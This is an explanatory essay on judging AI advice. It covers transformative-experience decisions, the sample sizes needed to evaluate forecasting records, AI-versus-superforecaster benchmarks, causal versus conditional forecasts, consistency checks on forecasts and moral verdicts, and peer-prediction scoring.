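The questions in a pamphlet seem to help readers, even though their answers can't change its advice. The strict formula for the value of a question leaves out this benefit because it counts only changes in the adviser's recommendation. A question about values can also change how the person seeking advice sees the decision. If a chatbot asks how much someone would give up to keep their Sundays with their parents, the question may be useful even if the chatbot ignores the answer, because the person has had to think about it.

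### Choices that change the person

Asking people about their values works best when those values are settled. Zhang and colleagues concede that preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, even one about shopping, and that their benchmark doesn't capture this. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some major choices change the values an adviser would ask about.

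Paul's main example is having a first child. People usually choose between two futures by imagining what each would be like for them and picking the better one. According to Paul, people can't do this with parenthood, because they can't know what it is like to have their own child until they have one. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about. Paul compares the choice to an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it, but perhaps they love it only because they are now vampires.

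Suppose Dana rates a life without children at 7 out of 10 and parenthood at 4, but after having a child would rate parenthood at 9 and a childless life at 3. A chatbot that based its advice on Dana's ratings today would advise against having a child. If Dana had one anyway, a chatbot that used Dana's ratings five years from now would support that choice. Dana would answer honestly both times, so asking more carefully today wouldn't remove the conflict.

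In one reply to Paul, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been bitten by a shark knows enough to avoid it. Similarly, Dana can learn from parents' accounts, studies of parents and past experience of caring for others.

Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) treats the unknown value as one more uncertainty. If research on similar people suggests a 70% chance that Dana would rate parenthood at 9 and a 30% chance of 2, the expected rating is

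0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

Paul worries that this approach would have Dana make an intimate decision from statistics about strangers. The statistics also don't show which of the two groups Dana belongs to, but the same is true of most medical decisions, and patients reasonably use statistics for those.

Neither reply says whose values should count if Dana's change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values a person has at different times. In a simplified version, Dana gives a weight of w to the later rating of 9 and 1 − w to the present rating of 4. Parenthood then scores

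4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w,

which is more than 7 only if w is above 0.6. Elizabeth Barnes (2015), in *What You Can Expect When You Don't Want to be Expecting*, defends people who give their present values priority. Someone who firmly doesn't want children can reasonably refuse to become a person who would be glad to have them. Paul suggests a different way to choose, which is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like and who one would become.

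In their replies, Dougherty and colleagues and Pettigrew make a good case that people can choose reasonably without knowing what an experience is like. The problem of changing values is harder, but it affects few of the questions people ask chatbots. Moving to another city may change a parent's tastes a little, but they will almost certainly still care about their children afterwards, so asking about dependants is still useful. On a choice like Dana's, an adviser can describe how similar people felt later and how widely they differed, but a confident recommendation would mean choosing w for Dana.

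## How far can an AI forecast be trusted before the outcome is known?

Dana's choice rested partly on a forecast that Dana had a 70% chance of coming to love parenthood. Dana couldn't check that number before deciding, but could look at how earlier forecasts from the same source had turned out. This helps more when the record is long and the new question resembles the old ones.

### How long a record has to be

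The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who correctly says 70% will still score worse than that three times in ten, so one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was.

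Over many such questions, the correct forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is 0.04 better than 0.25. On any one question the forecaster is either 0.16 ahead or 0.24 behind, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.183. The average over n questions varies less, with a standard error of 0.183/√n. A common rule treats a gap as real once it is two standard errors wide:

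2 × 0.183/√n = 0.04, so n = 84.

After 84 resolved questions, the correct forecaster has only about a 50% chance of passing this test, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 170 questions.

Similar forecasters are much harder to tell apart. If p is the true chance, and one forecaster says p while another is off by d, the same reasoning gives

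n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

Telling whether events forecast at 70% happen 70% or 65% of the time takes 1,344 questions. This calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. Ten forecasts about one war may all succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

### Matching the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from public forecasting sites such as Polymarket, where users bet on events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.081 against 0.101 for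 the best model.

By July 2026 the accuracy gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%. A short record can also produce p-values this high, so they don't prove equality, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

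ForecastBench now reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores, to which the last column adds the matching Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
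| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

As Harford explains, a forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that never did, so even the best are well short of certainty. The table also lists specialised systems separately from the general models behind most chatbots, and the general models do slightly worse than ordinary people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

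Metaculus, a forecasting site, has professionals and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means that they did equally well, and a negative one that the bots lost:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
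| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is tiny compared with how much scores vary between questions (p = 0.935). For the spring round, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or clearly worse. The choice of bots matters more, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

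In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one startup says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Repeated profits at market prices would be strong evidence of skill. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so a few success stories can't show how well the typical system performs.

### Objections to the comparison

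Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while AI systems have kept improving and now answer different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and under time pressure, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from the company, adds that Good Judgment normally assigns 16 or more people to a question and lets them update their forecasts, whereas about eight people answered each question on ForecastBench.

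The institute accepts part of this objection. Its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which it says becomes less reliable over time, and it has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results answer the objection better, because those professionals are not a frozen baseline. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin". They did until mid-2025, but their lead has since almost disappeared.

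The second objection is that, for questions taken from forecasting sites, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is already a good forecast, and a model can simply copy it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index for these questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system, which scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who scored 75.6, came closest to showing a real advantage over the price.

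So copying alone can't explain Cassi's result, though it could explain many others. With 527 entries, one or two might beat the price by luck, and neither Cassi's result nor the superforecasters' is significant after correcting for that many tests. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Uncorrected, p is 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. But only 57 of these questions had resolved for the superforecasters, so their ranking against Cassi is very uncertain.

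ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with it but only 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. The lower score is more relevant to someone asking about their own life, because no market sets a price on whether their firm will survive the year. The standard models lack the specialised systems' tools, so a chatbot that can search for relevant facts may do better.

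Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were 100% sure it would happen, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time. If an event happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 100% forecast scores 0, so that case adds almost nothing to the superforecasters' record. A more serious limit is that about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Traders consider those events nearly settled, while people usually want forecasts of events that could go either way.

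### What would happen if?

People facing a decision want to know what each option would lead to. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A causal forecast estimates the difference an action would make. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, shows that the two can favor opposite choices. The company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and if it didn't. The model answered 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

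The model's forecast put the chance of a pause law at only 1.5%, with the explanation that politicians would probably pass one only after a shock. A disaster is more likely after a shock, whatever the law does, so the forecast doesn't show that a pause is dangerous.

In an invented example of how far this can mislead, 200 of 10,000 possible futures contain a shock. Congress passes a pause in 100 of those 200 futures, but in only 49 of the 9,800 without a shock.

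| | Futures | Chance of disaster | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Shock, no pause | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Calm, pause | 49 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Calm, no pause | 9,751 | 7% | 683 |

The pause lowers the risk of disaster whether or not there is a shock. Yet disaster happens in 91.5 of the 149 futures with a pause (61%) and in 778 of the 9,851 without one (8%). These are correct conditional forecasts. A causal forecast compares the risk if Congress passed the pause in every future, which is 4.7%, with the risk if it passed the pause in none, which is 8.8%.

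An accurate forecast can also mislead people making personal decisions. A chatbot may be right that couples who start counselling are more likely than other couples to divorce within five years, even if counselling makes divorce less likely for each couple.

Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand conditions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person. Alexander heard this in conversation. The institute's claim of parity concerns ordinary forecasts, and the institute is working on a benchmark for conditional ones.

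One way to get a causal forecast is to split the future by every factor that might matter, such as the state of the economy or whether there is a war, and compare the branches that differ only in the action being considered. Ten yes-or-no factors make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, which would be impractical for a person to work through but easy for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works.

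FutureSearch tells its model to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option. It recommends this only if one specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Accepting a job in another city fits these conditions fairly well. The company says its system seems to work as well as a great human adviser, but bases this on the reasoning it has observed, not on outcomes.

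### Replaying history in a game

Researchers can't usually score a causal forecast, because history happens only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gets around this by using a world that can be replayed: Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight. The researchers play a game to turn 60, give forecasters a detailed report on it, and ask about turns 90 to 270. For a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing and continue from there.

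In one experiment the researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models examined closely forecast the altered game better when told about the change, by between 0.013 and 0.062 on average. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when it had to allow for the new republic, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. These results are compatible if knowing about a change helps a little but the altered game is still far harder to forecast.

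Two changes and one follow-up check are too few to measure how well AI makes causal forecasts, and Lee and colleagues call the experiments demonstrations. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both. One reason to doubt this is that the game's computer players follow fixed rules, while real people may react to a decision in ways nobody has seen before.

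Forecasts in the game were also less accurate further ahead. The nine models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the models did at the two longer distances. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. For each civilisation's treasury, they gave a low figure that the real amount should have fallen below only 10% of the time, but by turns 240 to 270 it fell below that figure about half the time. Someone who used such a forecast to decide how much to save for an emergency would save far too little.

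### When the past is a poor guide

Forecasters often do well by assuming that little will change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A good record on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would notice a break in a trend.

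AI progress was one such break. The tournament included questions on three tests, covering competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). It also covered gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
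|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI appears to have solved one in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 but nobody knew in early 2025 whether that would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one.

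A single event that happens despite a 5% forecast shouldn't discredit the forecaster, since one in twenty such events should happen. The repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence against the forecaster, but they probably share a cause, the unexpected speed-up, so they shouldn't count as many independent failures.

Users also cannot correct for the error by assuming that everything will happen faster than forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The tournament's participants also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

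A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who foresaw the technical progress of AI did much worse on its political and cultural effects. Extending a trend worked for computing power, but there may be no trend to extend when forecasting how a parliament will react. Similarly, a system that forecasts share prices well may be poor at predicting the answer to a one-off personal question, such as whether two brothers will make up, and its record doesn't include the hundreds of past quarrels that could test it.

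### Forecasts for 2100

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
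| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for the best arguments, moved neither group much. Participants' explanations included slow written exchanges and loyalty to their teams. Half of the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the remaining specialists may not have been typical.

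Past accuracy gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

In its spring round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events that resolved by May. An AI that matches superforecasters on questions like these hasn't shown that it can forecast events in 2100, and the superforecasters have no record at that range either. Building such a record would take decades, and by then developers will have replaced the model many times.

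The figures may also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and specialists are more used to probabilities, and an institute employee guessed that the wording affected them less, but the institute hadn't tested this.

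The tournament tried using how well participants predicted each other's forecasts as an early sign of reliability. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. It is not yet known whether they are more likely to be right, and people who are good at guessing what others think may simply hold more conventional views. Another possible early sign is whether a chatbot's forecasts are consistent with each other, which a user can test immediately.

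## Can consistency between answers stand in for a known truth?

Someone who asks an AI for a forecast about the year 2100 can't yet compare it with the outcome, but can ask a related question now and see whether the two answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* describes such tests in chess, forecasting and law. A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

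The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays better than any human, so no grandmaster can reliably check its judgement of a position. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

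The same method works for forecasts. The men's 100-metre world record can never get slower, so a forecast for 2032 shouldn't be slower than one for 2028. GPT-4 badly broke rules of this kind on 16% of the 50 questions that tested them. In law, judges may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but a longer criminal record shouldn't help. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail and then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

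### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose an AI gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader can treat these forecasts as prices, so a bet that pays 1 if a party wins costs 0.60.

1. The trader sells one bet on each party and collects 1.20.
2. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most 1.00.
3. The trader keeps 0.20 if either party wins, and all 1.20 if neither does.

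The trader makes this profit without knowing anything about politics. At least one of the forecasts must be too high by 10 percentage points or more, because the forecasts add up to 120% and the true chances add up to at most 100%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a version of this trade to measure inconsistency. In their market, each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the price of a bet from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If a forecaster gives 60% both to a party winning and to the same party not winning, the trader's best move is to bring both prices down to 50%. Whatever happens, the profit is

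ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041.

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from adding up to 100%, but they score 0.057. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100% because the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

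Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to eight language models, some of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score (where lower is better) once the outcomes were known. In the table, P(B if A) means the probability of B given that A happens. A correlation near 1 means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

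| Check | What must hold | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
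| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditions | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditions tracked accuracy best. One likely reason is that they are hard to pass without thinking about how events are connected. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, but fails the condition check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

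These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The trading measure therefore added only a little to an ordinary exam, although a second, statistical measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

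### Newer forecasters

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a similar test on 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.) The models answered 14 related questions about a share's return on the next trading day, such as whether it would fall in a certain range. The researchers calculated the guaranteed profit per unit staked and proved that it equals the smallest that the forecaster's largest error could be. The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a typical day, then, at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points or more.

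Ranking the models by consistency gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). But inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily share returns are so hard to predict that even a sensible forecaster can't score much better than a careless one. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data.

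GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the question included an irrelevant remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and much less consistent when it included a cheerful remark about the share. Repeating the question would not have exposed the problem, because the model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A user who asks related questions together may therefore see answers that agree only because the model could adjust them to each other.

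Developers can also make forecasts consistent after a model has produced them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its answers with the prices a trader would have set. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks they used, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. Their method lowered the Brier score of GPT-5.1 with news search from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%.

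| Method | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency between related forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | Down by more than 80% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | Down by about half |
| Smallest change that makes the numbers fit | −2.8% | None left |
| Untrained model that reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | None left |

The two methods that removed all inconsistency improved accuracy the least or made it worse. Yuan and colleagues' own method improved the Brier score by only 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning. A conflict between two forecasts shows which ones to recheck, but correcting them takes evidence about the events.

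### Why passing a check proves so little

Consistent forecasts can be less accurate than inconsistent ones. Suppose a party has a 10% chance of winning. One forecaster gives it a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of not winning. These forecasts are consistent, but both are 80 percentage points off. A second forecaster gives it a 15% chance of winning and a 90% chance of not winning. These add up to 105%, so a trader could make a sure profit by betting against both. But the second forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.09, compared with 0.73 for the first.

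More consistency checks wouldn't solve this problem, because any set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability passes them all, however badly it describes the world. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can find a bet that is sure to beat this forecaster, although anyone who bets against the forecast will almost certainly win.

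Passing consistency checks is weaker evidence that a forecaster is good when more bad forecasters also pass. Suppose half of all forecasters are good, and 95% of the good ones pass the checks, but so do 60% of the bad ones. A forecaster who passes has a 61% chance of being good (0.95/1.55), up only slightly from 50%, while one who fails has an 11% chance (0.05/0.45). If developers then train bad forecasters until 95% of them pass too, the checks no longer help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

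### Moral answers that change with the wording

Consistency checks on forecasts rely on the laws of probability, which forecasters accept regardless of what they predict. Moral questions have no equivalent agreed rules, but most people would accept that an adviser should give the same verdict on a situation when only the wording changes.

The earliest version of ChatGPT failed this test. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording or on chance. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each participant in an experiment about a runaway trolley. When the only way to save five people was to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice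 reversed the majority's judgement. Yet 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgement without it.

Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could notice that ChatGPT had also argued the opposite. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly remembered their adviser and its advice, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models more systematically. They compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 problems, including 13 moral dilemmas (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did and, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer no to both "Should I stop lending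 my brother money?" and "Should I keep lending my brother money?"

Both biases also appeared with everyday conflicts from Reddit. To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained to be a chatbot, but neither in the version without that training. Maier attributes the biases to training on what companies and users considered good behaviour. If so, this is another way that raters can teach a model a fault they can't see, since a rater who reads one "no" has no reason to suspect that the model would also answer "no" to the opposite question.

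### An injured deer

To separate a preference for inaction from a moral view, researchers need two versions of a dilemma in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs for *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is whether to give it. In the other the friend is about to act, and the question is whether to stop them.

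| Give permission? | Stop the friend? | What the two answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer lives on in pain |
| No | No | The adviser favours doing nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The adviser favours stepping in |

Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the pairs. The larger model did so less often in all three families where the researchers compared two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, so its low rate partly reflected a bias toward "yes". The researchers had chosen dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Double "no" answers averaged 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random selection from the larger pool.

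Answering "no" to both versions isn't always a mistake. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone might also refuse to order the deer's death and still think it wrong to overrule a friend who knows more about injured animals. The check assumes that the two versions don't differ in any way that matters morally, which is itself a moral view. By contrast, nobody can reasonably defend a forecast that gives 60% to both an event and its opposite.

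The same difficulty arises with personal advice. A chatbot might advise one person not to accept a job in another city, and advise another, who has already accepted it, not to withdraw. The chatbot may be favouring the status quo, or it may be rightly taking account of the second person's promise to the employer. Anyone comparing the two answers has to decide whether that promise matters before calling them inconsistent.

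### How newer models do

Newer models seem to handle simple rewording well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of dilemmas that differed only in wording. The models gave the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the pairs in every case. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could easily be 20 percentage points lower. The study also changed the demographic details of people in ten other dilemmas. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of them when it answered at once, and in one when it reasoned first.

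A larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that rewording is an easy test to pass. It used 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit. Small changes to the text reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, but this might be chance, since models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when nothing had changed. Telling the same story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%. Most of the unstable verdicts concerned ambiguous conflicts, where people are also more likely to want advice.

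Some of these reversals may be reasonable. When someone describes their own quarrel, a reader may allow for what they left out, which isn't necessary with a neutral narrator. But if the facts are the same, an adviser who changes sides a quarter of the time is responding partly to how the story is told.

The format of a test can also affect its results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the researchers relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A single run of a moral questionnaire therefore can't show what a model's moral position is, or whether it has one.

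In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether training a model to argue well would also improve its moral judgement. They had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and judge which arguments were better. They then trained the model on those judgements.

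| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer answers that depended less on the order of the options. It did no better on any of the other measures and slightly worse on two. The second row is also a consistency check, because the model gets the same conflict described from each side and should not agree with both. Training that improved one kind of consistency had almost no effect on another. Larger models might respond differently, but a model's answers can become firmer and more stable without its judgement improving.

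### Scoring answers without an answer key

A consistency check compares one adviser's answers with each other. Another approach is to compare answers from different people and pay them in a way that makes honesty their best strategy, even though nobody knows the truth.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one such method, peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards a report for how much it helps to predict somebody else's report. In one common form, the score for my report is

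ln[P(your report, given mine) / P(your report)].

Suppose two inspectors examine used cars, half of which are faulty. Each inspector reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. An inspector therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when they don't. If the other inspector is honest, each strategy has this average score:

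| Strategy | Reports agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always report a fault | 50% | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite of what one believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Honest reports score best, and nobody has to take a car apart to work out the scores. But suppose both inspectors learned from the same manual and always reach the same verdict. Each then scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, ten times as much as the independent inspectors, whether the manual is right about 80% of cars or 20%. The method gives its highest score to their agreement, although it is as uninformative as that of Goldman's master and disciple.

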